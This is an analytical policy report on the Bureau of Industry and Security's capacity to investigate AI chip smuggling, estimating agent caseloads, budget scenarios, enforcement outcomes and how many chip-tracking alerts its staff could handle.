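Gregory Dunlap, who ran the Los Angeles field office until May 2025, told Export Compliance Daily later that year that most field offices have about 10 to 12 agents covering several states. BIS listed nine field offices in its 2026 budget request, three smaller offices, and 18 cities where its agents work from the premises of the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations or the Defense Department's criminal investigators.

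A large chip case that occupied three agents would take up more than a quarter of the staff in an office of 11. Chip leads may also cluster in a few places. Nvidia's headquarters, for example, is a short drive from the San Jose office. BIS can move agents or ask another office for help, but someone then has to take over the cases those agents leave behind.

### How many cases each agent has

In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the average caseload per agent as 26 cases and 19 leads in the summary, but as 23 cases on the page that justifies the new positions. The bureau does not explain the difference, which may come from using different dates or from counting only agents in the field. With 150 agents, the averages imply about 3,900 and 3,450 open cases.

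According to the request, FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar export work typically handle 6 to 10 cases each. By that measure, BIS agents have two to four times as many. But the request was written to obtain more money, and there are several reasons to think the agencies count different things as cases.

BIS can close a minor case with a warning letter. It sent 455 of them in fiscal year 2025, seven for every conviction. An FBI agent who works only on criminal cases would probably not open a file on many of these, so the average FBI case is likely to be larger than the average BIS case.

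Several agencies may also count the same investigation. Dunlap said many BIS agents might be managing 30 cases at once, but that BIS did not lead all of them. An agent who attends a monthly meeting on an FBI case may count it as one of the 30, and the FBI agent who does most of the work will count it too. Other cases may be open but inactive. If a suspect lives in China and nobody can arrest him, the file can stay open for years after a grand jury has charged him.

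These differences probably explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If only half of a BIS agent's 23 cases were active, the agent would still have more than an FBI agent at the top of the range. Comparing hours worked per case would be better, but BIS does not publish those figures.

The request also says that 193 more agents would bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases. Dividing 3,450 cases among 343 agents gives about 10 each, and dividing 3,900 gives about 11. The claim is therefore barely true for the lower figure, and only if the new agents open no new cases. But BIS had about 2,850 leads waiting, or 19 per agent. If agents turned half of them into cases, the average would be 14 or 15.

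No newer average has appeared. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement officials still had more cases and leads than their counterparts elsewhere, but gave no number. If the total caseload has not changed since the 2026 request, 200 agents would have 17 to 20 cases each. Recruits will have fewer at first, so experienced agents will have more.

### Why a high caseload does not mean high output

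An agent's caseload shows how much work is waiting. The number of cases the agent finishes depends on how many hours the agent has and how many hours each case takes.

Federal criminal investigators generally work about 50 hours a week, for which they receive extra pay. After leave and training, an agent might have 2,000 working hours a year. If a quarter of those hours go to reviewing leads, holding suspicious shipments, visiting exporters and checking foreign buyers, 1,500 remain for cases. At 300 hours per case, the agent would finish five a year.

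If an agent has 23 open cases and finishes five a year, the average case stays open for 4.6 years, which is close to the four to five years the inspector general's auditors reported. An agent with eight open cases who worked equally fast would also finish five a year, but the average case would stay open for only 1.6 years.

At five cases per agent a year, 150 agents would finish 750. Known outcomes for fiscal year 2025 total about 530 (455 warning letters, 65 convictions and 11 civil settlements). The other 220 or so could be cases that agents closed without action. The comparison is rough, because some investigations produce several convictions and many warning letters must take far less than 300 hours.

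Agents need more than one case at a time, since they would otherwise have nothing to do while a bank looks for records. But when an agent has 23 cases, most of them are waiting for the agent. During the delay, suspects can move goods, witnesses can forget details and phone companies can delete data. Opening a case on every chip lead would increase the number of open chip investigations without producing more results.

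BIS can put chip cases first. If Selat's case took priority over an agent's 23 others and needed 300 hours, each of the others would finish about ten weeks later. A supervisor might accept that delay for one important case, but five such cases in a row would keep the agent from all other casework for about a year.

According to the budget request quoted by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a larger force would let agents "strike earlier in the lifecycle of a violation". This is reasonable, because leads would wait less time.

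### The engineers' share of the work

Agents can't finish cases faster than engineers can make license determinations. In fiscal year 2023, the licensing arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 3,411 determinations. Of these, 1,476 were for BIS agents and 1,935, or 57 percent, were for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

Sending a chip case to the FBI therefore saves a BIS agent's time but not a BIS engineer's. The staffing ratio in the 2026 request, 33 technical staff to about 150 BIS agents, thus leaves out much of the demand for the engineers' time. If the FBI assigned more agents to chip smuggling, the engineers would have more work even though the ratio had not changed.

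If the 33 people each worked 1,600 hours a year on nothing else, they could spend about 15 hours on each of 3,411 determinations. In practice they have less time, because some must also explain technical threats to agents and testify in court. BIS does not publish how long agents wait for an answer.

Chip cases may be easier than average in one respect, because smugglers deal in a small number of Nvidia products. Once an engineer has worked out the performance of an H200, BIS can reuse the result in later cases. A machine tool case may involve a model that nobody at BIS has examined before. The harder questions, about ownership and rented computing power, can't be answered until an agent has found the facts.

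Dunlap thought BIS might put technical experts inside Export Enforcement, so that agents would not have to send every question to the licensing arm in Washington. BIS appears to have decided against this, since Kessler placed the 38 engineers in the 2027 request under Export Administration. The engineers would still increase the number of determinations, but they would report to managers who also have license applications to process.

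### What the agents produce in a year

The table collects the yearly figures from BIS and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. Officials hold a detained shipment while they check it, but confiscate seized goods. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Fiscal year | Convictions | Administrative actions | Detentions | Seizures | Warning letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
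| 2020 | 36 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 50 | 57 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 67 | 147 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | – | nearly 70 | over 700 | over 2,600 | – |
| 2025 | 65 | 53 | 705 | 232 | 455 |

Convictions nearly doubled between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed about level. In 2025 there were 65 convictions and about 150 agents, or about one conviction per agent every two years and four months. Seizures fell by more than 90 percent in one year. BIS doesn't explain the drop, but it seems more likely that the agency changed what it counts than that its agents did far less work.

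BIS counted 162 indictments in calendar year 2025, up from 112 in 2024. The increase should lead to more convictions, but it will also lead to more trials and plea negotiations, and the agents who prepare for those will have less time to open cases.

None of the convictions that BIS lists for 2025 concerns AI chips. The list covers 63 of the year's 65 convictions, leaving out two that a court sealed, and 28 of those listed concern guns, gun parts or ammunition. The closest to AI chip cases are the convictions of Cadence and of a man who sent chip-making equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS lists each defendant separately, so five of the entries come from a single scheme to steal gas masks and optical devices from the US government.

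The 53 administrative actions overstate the number of new civil cases even more. Twenty-nine took away the export rights of people already convicted in court. Another 13 were temporary denial orders, which bar a company from receiving or shipping US goods to prevent further violations. All but two of these renewed or amended earlier orders, mostly against Russian airlines. The other 11 were settlements, including Cadence's, which is also counted among the convictions.

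The same adjustment makes the recent decline look smaller. The "nearly 70" actions in 2024 included 42 orders against people with convictions, which leaves at most 28 others, compared with 24 in 2025. Fine totals are also a poor guide to workload, because one settlement accounted for $252 million of the roughly $258 million in civil penalties that Mondaq reports for the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026.

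Agents also do work that may never become a case. Between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the end of 2023, they detained about 559 shipments bound for Russia, according to JD Supra. That is about 25 a month. The 2026 request reports more than 3,000 company visits, meetings with other agencies and direct interventions in one fiscal year, or about 20 per agent. Some of this prevents violations with less work than a prosecution would take, but it still takes up the same agents' time.

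### AI chip prosecutions

The largest case so far is *United States v. Liaw*, the prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men in March 2026. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, cofounded Super Micro and was an executive vice president and board member. BIS led the investigation jointly with another agency. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. In July, Kessler was still describing the case as an indictment.

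BIS has not published the date of the first tip or the number of agents involved, so any estimate of the hours spent on the investigation is a guess. If four BIS agents each spent half their casework time on it for two years, the total would be 6,000 hours, as much time as 20 of the simpler cases in the example. That might still be a reasonable use of time. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, $2.5 billion would pay for about 62,500 chips, so agents would have spent about one hour for every ten chips.

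In February 2026 Peters told a House subcommittee about recent indictments and arrests for AI chip smuggling in southern Texas and central Florida. He cited them as evidence that his small staff "punches well above its weight", but did not say how long the investigations took or how many agents worked on them. The Megaspeed investigation had produced no charges against the company after about two years.

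The time from arrest to sentence can be much shorter than the investigation. Agents arrested a California man in 2024 on charges of trying to ship guns and military equipment to North Korea, and a court sentenced him to eight years in August 2025, less than 20 months later. A contested trial of executives over billions of dollars' worth of transactions will probably take longer.

The number of prosecutions may be a better guide to capacity than the length of any one case. The government counts six semiconductor smuggling investigations that led to charges in 22 months, or about three a year, though others may still be under way.

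A second measure comes from an earlier program, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Commerce and Justice Departments set up in February 2023. It joined BIS, FBI and Homeland Security agents with local prosecutors to pursue illegal transfers of advanced technology. The program began with 14 local teams and had 17 by the end of 2024. BIS reports that the teams had brought 26 criminal cases by then, a little less than one per team per year. Those cases covered all kinds of advanced technology going to China, Russia and Iran, and each team had help from at least three investigative agencies.

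The teams' members also had other work, so the program doesn't show how many cases a full-time chip unit could bring. But both measures suggest that prosecutors will charge only a handful of chip cases a year unless many more agents and prosecutors work on them.

### The five-year limit

The government generally has five years from a violation to bring a case. In the Selat example, suppose someone removed the servers in January 2028. The software waits two weeks, the analyst takes a month, and Malaysia takes four months to arrange the visit, so the lead reaches an agent in about July. That leaves about four and a half years before the limit expires in January 2033.

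An agent with 23 cases who finished five a year and took them strictly in order would complete this one after 4.6 years, just too late. In practice, agents prioritize cases that are about to expire, and prosecutors only have to file charges before the deadline, not finish the trial. A company negotiating a civil settlement can also agree to suspend the limit. Even so, BIS will lose some cases it could have won, because the queues are long and the limit is five years.

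Tracking should reduce this problem, because an alert can arrive within weeks of a diversion. Cases that BIS discovers late are most at risk. If a data center disclosed in early 2027 that it had unlawfully rented chips to a Chinese company in 2023, the government would have less than two years to act on it.

Peters asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit to ten years, as it had done for most economic sanctions in April 2024, according to Mondaq. An extension would help with complex schemes that stay hidden for years, and suspects could no longer count on a slow investigation to protect them. It could not revive criminal charges that had already expired. BIS would also need to require exporters to keep records for longer than the current five years, since companies could otherwise lawfully discard evidence while investigators still had time to bring a case.

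A longer limit would keep some cases open that now expire, but it would not give agents more hours. So the average caseload could rise while the number of cases finished each year stayed the same.

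## Calculating how many alerts could be investigated in a year

If BIS gave a tenth of its enforcement time to AI chips, it could handle about 610 escalated alerts a year with its present staff. Analysts would review all 610 at their desks, officers would visit about 92 sites, and agents would take on about 49 cases. The total would rise to about 730 once all the overseas officials BIS has funded are at work. If Congress approved the full 2027 budget request, the total would reach about 1,430, but not before spring 2028. These figures depend heavily on assumptions, most of all the assumption that AI chips would get a tenth of enforcement time.

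### How the stages combine

BIS has fully handled an alert when it has done the desk review and any visit or case the alert needed. The stage that runs out of time first therefore sets the limit. Suppose BIS can do *D* desk reviews, *V* visits and *C* cases a year, a share *v* of alerts needs a visit, and a share *c* becomes cases. Then:

alerts handled = the smallest of *D*, *V* / *v* and *C* / *c*

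Suppose that in a year analysts can review 2,000 alerts, officers can make 144 visits (a tenth of the checks BIS made in fiscal year 2024), and agents can finish 150 chip cases. If a quarter of alerts need a visit and a quarter become cases, officers can cover 144 / 0.25 = 576 alerts and agents can cover 150 / 0.25 = 600. BIS can therefore handle 576 alerts, and hiring more analysts would not raise that number.

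The 150 cases in the example come from the earlier formula for a steady caseload, rearranged:

cases finished per year = agents × open cases per agent ÷ years per case

If 150 agents each handle ten cases at a time and each case takes two years, the bureau can investigate 750 cases a year. If it devotes a fifth of its effort to AI chips, 150 of those cases would be about chips.

BIS agents have more cases than that, and the cases last longer. At 23 to 26 cases per agent and four to five years per case, 150 agents would finish between 690 and 975 cases a year. The round numbers give a result in the same range because they understate the caseload and the duration by about the same factor.

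The formula does not work for new agents, who start with few cases and may finish hardly any in their first two years, even when working full time.

### The inputs

The table lists the values used for the present staff. Only the number of end-use checks is a published count that needs no adjustment.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Special agents in the United States | 185 | Derived from press figures: just under 200 agents, about a dozen of them abroad |
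| Agent's time for cases | 1,500 hours a year | Assumed |
| Agent's time per case | 300 hours | Assumed |
| Enforcement analysts | 55 | Estimated from staffing figures |
| Analyst's working time | 1,600 hours a year | Assumed |
| Desk review | 12 hours | Assumed |
| End-use checks, all goods | 1,840 a year | Sourced: Bureau of Industry and Security, fiscal year 2025 |
| Time for a data-center visit | Twice an average check | Assumed |
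| Alerts that need a visit | 15 percent | Assumed |
| Alerts that become cases | 8 percent | Assumed |
| Staff time spent on AI chips | 10 percent | Assumed |

The hours are the weakest part of this calculation because BIS doesn't publish how long each task takes. Its 2016 workload assessment covered this, so the agency once had better numbers than the ones used here.

The 15 percent comes from the earlier example, in which analysts forwarded 126 of 810 escalated alerts. Some of the 126 would go straight to an agent, so the share needing a visit could be a little lower. It could be much higher if companies abroad ignored the analysts' letters.

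The 8 percent is 65 cases from 810 alerts, assuming that all 50 real diversions in that example became cases, along with a fifth of the 76 false alarms that analysts passed on. A fifth is the share of Russia-related checks that ended without a favorable rating.

An analyst also has to arrange each visit and write up the result, but this is unlikely to limit the number of visits. The eight specialists interviewed by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General were responsible for 502 Russia-related checks in fiscal year 2023, or about 63 each. At that rate, two of them could manage 92 chip visits, although the missing records from 2023 suggest that they were working too fast.

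Visits before export could take up more of the officers' time. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 took place before BIS decided on a license. Advanced chips now need licenses for five more countries, so BIS may want to inspect more data centers before it approves sales, and the same officers would have to make those visits.

### What the present staff could handle

A tenth of the analysts' time is 55 × 1,600 × 0.1 = 8,800 hours. At 12 hours per review, that is enough for about 730 alerts.

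A tenth of the 2025 checking capacity is 184 average checks, or 92 data-center visits. If 15 percent of alerts need a visit, 92 visits are enough for about 610 alerts.

The 185 agents have 277,500 hours a year for cases. If they spent a tenth of that time, 27,750 hours, on chip cases, they could finish about 92 at 300 hours each, enough for about 1,160 alerts.

Visits limit BIS to 610 alerts a year, the smallest of the three results. Analysts could review another 120 alerts, but about 18 of those would need a visit that staff would not have time to make. If BIS counted only desk reviews, it could report having investigated 730 alerts.

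The calculation uses the 2025 checking capacity because many of the posts BIS has added abroad since then may still be empty. If all 25 officials abroad worked at the 2025 pace, BIS could make about 180 chip visits, enough for 1,200 alerts. The limit would then be the 730 alerts that the analysts can handle.

Reaching that pace may take years. BIS told the auditors that it had opened three of its ten overseas posts in 2022, but the number of checks barely changed in 2023, was no higher in 2024, and rose sharply only in 2025. A new officer must get to know the host government before visits become routine, and some of the newer posts may be in places with fewer buyers to check.

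### What the 2027 budget could add

The budget scenarios compare present staffing with the Senate's $414.2 million draft for 2027 and the full $450 million request.

The full request would add about 250 agents in the United States, 57 analysts and 40 officers abroad. If 9 percent of the new positions were vacant, as in 2024, BIS would gain 228 agents, 52 analysts and 36 officers. The Senate draft would pay for roughly 310 of the 370 new enforcement positions. With the same mix of jobs and vacancy rate, BIS would gain 191 agents, 43 analysts and 30 officers.

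"First year" in the next table means the 12 months after Congress passes a full-year budget, assumed here to happen on April 1, 2027. New agents take six months to hire and six to train, so they do no casework in the first year. New analysts also take six months to hire but only three to train, so they work for the last three months. New officers abroad make no visits in the first year. Under either larger budget, experienced agents spend one day a week for six months on training recruits instead of on casework.

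The middle columns give the number of alerts for which each stage would have enough time.

| Scenario | Desk reviews | Visits | Cases | Alerts handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff, first year | 730 | 610 | 1,160 | 610 |
| Senate draft, first year | 880 | 610 | 1,040 | 610 |
| Full request, first year | 910 | 610 | 1,040 | 610 |
| Present staff, all posts working | 730 | 1,200 | 1,160 | 730 |
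| Senate draft, recruits trained | 1,310 | 2,550 | 2,350 | 1,310 |
| Full request, recruits trained | 1,430 | 2,820 | 2,580 | 1,430 |

In the first year, the larger budgets do not change the total, because the number of visits limits it and the new officers have not started work. The budgets also reduce casework slightly, because experienced agents spend time training recruits.

Once BIS has trained the recruits, the full request would let it handle roughly twice as many alerts. The Senate draft would allow 92 percent of that. Desk reviews would be the limit in both cases, because the request adds far more agents than analysts. If some of the 57 new analysts prepared cases instead of reviewing alerts, the limit would be lower.

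Because the other columns have spare time, the result would also hold if some of the assumptions were wrong. For example, if every officer BIS has added since 2025 made only half as many visits as the original 12, the full request would still allow enough visits for about 1,700 alerts.

License determinations could also limit how many alerts BIS can investigate. In fiscal year 2023, BIS engineers made 1,476 determinations for the agency's own agents, or about two for each of the 750 cases that 150 agents would finish. With 185 agents and the same demand from other agencies, the engineers would have to make about 3,800 determinations a year, 11 percent more than they made in 2023. Fewer than 200 of them would be for chip cases, so BIS could make those first. The 38 engineers in the full request would be enough to keep up with the new agents.

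### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 730 alerts that the current staff could handle with all overseas posts working.

| Input changed | Less favorable value | Alerts handled | More favorable value | Alerts handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on AI chips (10 percent) | 5 percent | 370 | 20 percent | 1,470 |
| Time per desk review (12 hours) | 24 hours | 370 | 7 hours | 1,160 |
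| Alerts that need a visit (15 percent) | 50 percent | 360 | 7.5 percent | 730 |
| Alerts that become cases (8 percent) | 16 percent | 580 | 4 percent | 730 |
| Time per case (300 hours) | 600 hours | 580 | 150 hours | 730 |

The share of time BIS spends on chips matters most because it affects all three stages. If BIS gave chips a third of its time, it could handle about 2,400 alerts with its current staff, which is more than it could handle if its full budget request were granted and chips got a tenth of its time. The share is also the only input that BIS's leaders can change by themselves, though raising it would leave less time for firearms, machine tools and everything else.

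With combined search, analysts could review about 1,260 alerts a year, but agents would run out of time at 1,160, so speeding up desk reviews further would not raise the total.

The number of visits already limits the total in the first year, so the total depends on the share of alerts that need a visit. If that share were 25 percent instead of 15, the total would fall from 610 alerts to about 370. At 50 percent, it would be 184.

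**Case length.** In the next table, each of the 185 agents has ten open cases, and only the length of a case changes. The last column shows how many alerts the agents would have time to investigate.

| Years per case | Cases finished per agent per year | Implied hours per case | Chip cases finished | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 185 | 2,310 |
| 2 | 5 | 300 | 92 | 1,160 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 600 | 46 | 580 |

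Case length appears to have a large effect because the table holds the number of open cases constant. An agent with ten open cases can finish twice as many a year only by spending half as much working time on each. Keeping fewer cases open at a time would shorten the average case without raising the number finished.

An average of 300 hours may be far too low for chip smuggling cases. The earlier estimate for the Super Micro investigation was 6,000 hours of BIS agents' time. Prosecutors have brought charges in about three chip investigations a year, though BIS does not necessarily lead all of them. If BIS spent 6,000 hours on each of three cases a year, it would use 18,000 of the 27,750 hours available for chips, leaving enough for about 32 simple 300-hour cases. It could then investigate 35 cases a year instead of 92, enough to cover only about 440 alerts.

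In that situation, agents' time would be the limit even in the first year. BIS could avoid this limit by having agents spend more than a tenth of their time on chips, and a supervisor with a multibillion-dollar case would probably do so, but this would take hours away from other investigations.

### Checking the estimate against hours and past results

Adding together all the staff's working hours gives an upper limit for the estimate. An average alert takes an analyst 12 hours. It also takes an agent about 24 hours, because 8 percent of alerts become cases that take 300 hours each. If an officer abroad works 1,600 hours and makes 135 checks a year, a data-center visit takes about 24 hours, or 3.6 hours averaged over all alerts. The total is about 40 hours per alert.

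A tenth of the time of 55 analysts, 25 officials abroad and 185 agents comes to about 40,500 hours, enough for roughly 1,000 alerts at 40 hours each. BIS could reach that number only if agents and analysts could do each other's work. The earlier figure of 730 is lower because analysts run out of time while agents still have about 10,000 hours left. BIS could use those hours for chip leads from other sources, such as tips from companies, but they would not be enough for two investigations the size of the Super Micro case.

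For agents alone, the assumption of 300 hours per case fits their known caseloads and case lengths only if each agent actually has 1,500 hours a year for casework.

The results for fiscal year 2025 are a more independent test. That year's warning letters equaled 61 percent of the estimated 750 finished cases, its convictions 9 percent, and its settlements between 1 and 2 percent. In the scenario with 730 alerts, BIS would open about 59 chip cases. If these cases ended in the same proportions, they would lead to about 36 warning letters, five convictions and one settlement, and agents would close about 17 without action.

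Five convictions a year is plausible. Prosecutors have charged about nine defendants a year with chip smuggling, and some of those cases came mainly from other agencies.

The scenarios for 2027 assume that BIS's output grows in proportion to its staff, and the past decade gives some support for this. End-use checks grew about as fast as Export Enforcement's staff, staying at about six per position. GAO's combined count of preventive actions (such as detentions and warning letters) and cases that led to charges rose from 1,403 in 2013 to 1,846 in 2023, but fell slightly per position, from 8.2 to 7.5.

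But that growth was slow, while the full request would add 370 positions at once. Nothing in the record shows how well the agency would absorb them.

Total penalties are not useful for this test, because a few very large cases can dominate them. They rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler.

### Errors that change the answer

Small mistakes in the inputs matter less than confusion about what the numbers count. The table gives the effect of the likeliest mistakes.

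| Mistake | Wrong result | Result used here |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all 299 enforcement positions as agents | 150 chip cases a year | 92 |
| Treating open cases as a year's output | 3,450 cases in 2025 | 750 |
| Combining ten cases per agent, as at the FBI, with BIS's four and a half years per case | 333 cases in 2025 | 750 |
| Assuming that all enforcement staff work only on chips | 7,300 alerts handled | 730 |
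| Counting each silent chip as an alert | 12,000 alerts a year before screening | 7,600 |

Several of these mistakes compound one another. Assigning 23 cases to each of the 299 positions and assuming that every case was a chip case finished within the year would give 6,877, about 75 times the estimate of 92.

Counting each chip as a separate alert has the opposite effect and makes the task look impossible. If the 64 silent chips at Selat counted as 64 alerts, their desk review would appear to take 768 hours instead of 12. Reviewing all 12,000 chip alerts separately would take 90 analysts, but BIS has perhaps 55.

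A subtler error is to count all paid time as time spent on cases. In its 2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that new positions would provide 78 percent of a full year's paid work in their first year. Applying that ratio to the 228 agents in the full request would give about 178 agent-years and 89 extra chip cases. With a budget in April and slower hiring, the correct number of extra chip cases in the first 12 months is zero.

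### Comparing capacity with expected alerts

In the earlier example, one million tracked chips produced about 7,600 false site alerts a year and 50 real ones. If BIS can handle *N* of *A* site alerts, software has to close the remaining share, 1 − *N*/*A*, without human review. The table applies this formula to one million chips and to three million, which would produce about 22,950 site alerts.

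| Scenario | Alerts handled | Share to close automatically, one million chips | Share to close automatically, three million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, any budget | 610 | 92 percent | 97 percent |
| Present staff, all posts working | 730 | 90 percent | 97 percent |
| Senate draft, recruits trained | 1,310 | 83 percent | 94 percent |
| Full request, recruits trained | 1,430 | 81 percent | 94 percent |

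Even with the largest budget, software would have to close four out of five alerts. If the number of tracked chips tripled, the increase in alerts would exceed the increase in investigations that the full budget request could fund.

Software would have to close a smaller share of alerts if faults tend to affect whole sites together. If isolated chip failures caused only half the chip alerts, one million chips would produce about 4,700 false site alerts, and software would have to close 87 percent of them in the first year. Annual audits that produced 100 alerts would need no automatic screening, because BIS could review every alert and make the 15 or so visits required.

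The difficulty in closing 92 percent of alerts is keeping the ones that point to real diversions. Software that closed 92 percent at random would discard 46 of the 50 diversions. To pass on 45 of the 50 and stay within BIS's capacity of about 610 alerts, software could let through no more than about 7.5 percent of the false alarms.

BIS would also find it hard to tell whether the software had missed anything. Suppose it had wrongly closed five real cases among about 7,000 alerts. If analysts reviewed a random 30 of the closed alerts, they would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any of the five. To have a 50 percent chance, they would have to review about 900, which is more than their whole capacity for chip alerts.

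If screening worked as well as in the earlier example and left 810 escalated alerts, BIS would be unable to investigate about 200 of them in the first year. It could cover those without hiring anyone if analysts spent 11 percent of their time on chips instead of 10, and officers abroad spent 13 percent. The 65 resulting cases would need only 7 percent of agents' time if none of them was very large.

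Alerts from three million chips would be much harder for BIS to handle. The 2,430 escalated alerts would take a third of the analysts' time and about a fifth of the agents'. They would require about 365 visits, or 40 percent of the 2025 checking capacity. That share would fall to 20 percent if all 25 officials abroad were working at full pace. BIS shifted its checks toward Russia and Belarus on this scale in 2023, but it followed up on them poorly.

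## Ways to raise the number of alerts investigated

With its present staff, BIS would be limited first by the number of site visits it can make and then, once its new overseas posts are working, by its analysts' time. A proposal will raise the number of alerts investigated only if it adds capacity at those stages or reduces the work they require. Most proposals before Congress would instead make other changes, such as adding agents, raising fines or bringing in more tips. Several former officials argue that the Commerce Department's leadership is the bigger obstacle.

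### More staff

Kessler has said that enforcement should be "orders of magnitude larger", which is far more than his own budget request, which would multiply its positions by 2.2. A staff ten times the present size would have 2,990 positions and cost about $1.2 billion a year at the 2026 average cost per position. With the same mix of jobs, it could handle about 7,300 of the 7,600 alerts that one million chips might produce before any screening.

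Outside groups have mostly backed the smaller figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees in April to support the $215 million increase in the 2027 request. ARI argued that BIS needs more officers on the ground and better technical infrastructure because smugglers use shell companies in places with little enforcement. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* compares BIS, which had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, with at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. Congress has since raised the BIS budget to $235 million.

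The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers BIS under-resourced. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made profits of about $140 million in three reported cases. That is about 1.6 times the full 2024 enforcement budget of $86 million. The paper gives the ratio as more than double because it uses an annual budget of $55 million, which matches only the part of the 2024 enforcement budget that the government classifies as defense-related.

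These comparisons show that smugglers are well funded, but not which jobs BIS should fill. Under the earlier assumptions, the full 2027 request would let BIS handle about 1,430 alerts a year, limited by the number of analysts. Hiring 50 more analysts instead of 50 of the new agents would raise the total to about 2,090. But if agents also had three cases a year as large as Super Micro, the smaller number of agents would limit BIS to about 1,560, and most of the gain would disappear.

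Officers abroad matter most in the first year, when the number of visits limits how many alerts BIS can investigate. A bill from Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove would require BIS to keep at least 30 officers abroad. Her office put the number at 11 in April, while Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas in July. Her office may have used an old figure, or most of the new posts may have been empty in the spring. If they are still empty, filling them would let BIS investigate more chip alerts in 2027 than hiring agents would.

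### Whether agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Mondaq. Peters made a similar case in February, citing fiscal year 2025, when enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million. The figures for fiscal year 2024 are very different. The table combines figures from Peters, the Bureau of Industry and Security and Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

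| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $87 million |
| Civil penalties | $6.5 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines | $5 million | $84 million |
| Forfeitures | $3 million | $81 million |
| Restitution | $15 million | $5 million |
| Total brought in | about $30 million | about $278 million |
| Brought in per dollar spent | $0.34 | $3.20 |

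Over the two years combined, enforcement brought in about $1.80 for every dollar spent. Half of the 2024 total was restitution, which compensates victims and is not government revenue.

Much of the change comes from one company, the chip-design software maker Cadence, which owed $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. The other ten settlements that year came to about $13 million, an average of $1.3 million each. Cadence's criminal case also ended that fiscal year, so it accounts for some of the money from criminal cases. In fiscal year 2026, the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials similarly raised the total.

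IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* reports that annual civil and criminal penalties since fiscal year 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. Penalties in a median year would cover a third of what enforcement cost in 2025.

BIS's own long-run average is much higher. In its 2026 budget request, the agency wrote that each agent had generated over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. It cited $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. At that rate, even 100 agents would have generated $330 million a year, more than ten times the median. ZTE and Seagate together would account for less than two fifths of the total since 2012. BIS may have counted penalties from cases it shared with other agencies.

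An average is also a poor guide to what an additional agent would bring in. BIS wants about $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. To match Lutnick's ratio, they would have to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion a year on top of what the present staff bring in. In calendar year 2025, all of BIS's cases brought in $324 million. Few companies are as large as Applied Materials, and BIS has presumably already pursued some of the most promising cases.

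The fines would also arrive late, because cases generally take four to five years. Agents who begin casework in 2028 would bring in most of their fines from about 2032 onward. By then the government would have spent about $900 million on five years of the larger enforcement budget. The fines go to the Treasury, so BIS could use them to hire people only if Congress appropriated the money.

### Why large fines say little about smuggling

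Cadence, Applied Materials and Seagate have American offices, bank accounts and shareholders, so BIS can find their records and collect penalties from them. None of the three cases concerned AI chips. IAPS points out that chip smuggling often involves small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalize such a company, and the company may not have enough money to pay.

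In the Selat example, the two missing servers hold 16 chips, worth $640,000 at the price assumed earlier. The maximum civil fine would be twice that, or $1.28 million. An agent's 300 hours would cost about $61,000 at the 2026 average per position, so 5% of the maximum fine would cover that. But Selat's owners live in Hong Kong and could close the company, so BIS might collect nothing unless the California broker had money.

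IAPS replies that the larger server builders and distributors are typically headquartered in the United States, and that many foreign companies have assets there or depend on its financial system. CNAS adds that several smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. These are good reasons to investigate suppliers as well as the companies that received the chips, though they do not show that BIS could have proved the cases or collected the penalties.

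If Congress judged enforcement by the revenue it raises, supervisors would have a reason to have agents investigate a cooperative American manufacturer before Selat. The better argument for hiring agents is that they can keep chips from people not allowed to have them. Fines do not reflect this benefit, which is harder to measure.

### Checks by companies

Chip companies know their customers better than BIS does and could resolve some alerts before an analyst sees them. If they correctly closed a quarter of the 810 escalated alerts in the earlier example, about 610 would remain, which is as many as BIS's current staff could handle in the first year.

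CNAS recommends that companies adopt "compliance-plus" measures. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), these include using software to scan for smuggling, verifying customers' addresses, banning resale in their contracts and auditing distributors' sales data. CNAS also wants BIS to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold to a new owner, and says existing law allows this. A register of these notices would help with the analysts' slowest work. If it saved 2.5 of the 12 hours that a desk review takes, analysts could review about 930 alerts a year instead of 730.

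CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved shipping companies, which would have to tell BIS when a shipment failed to arrive on time. BIS could then make a spot check soon after the missed delivery. But each report would be another alert, and ordinary shipping delays would cause many of them.

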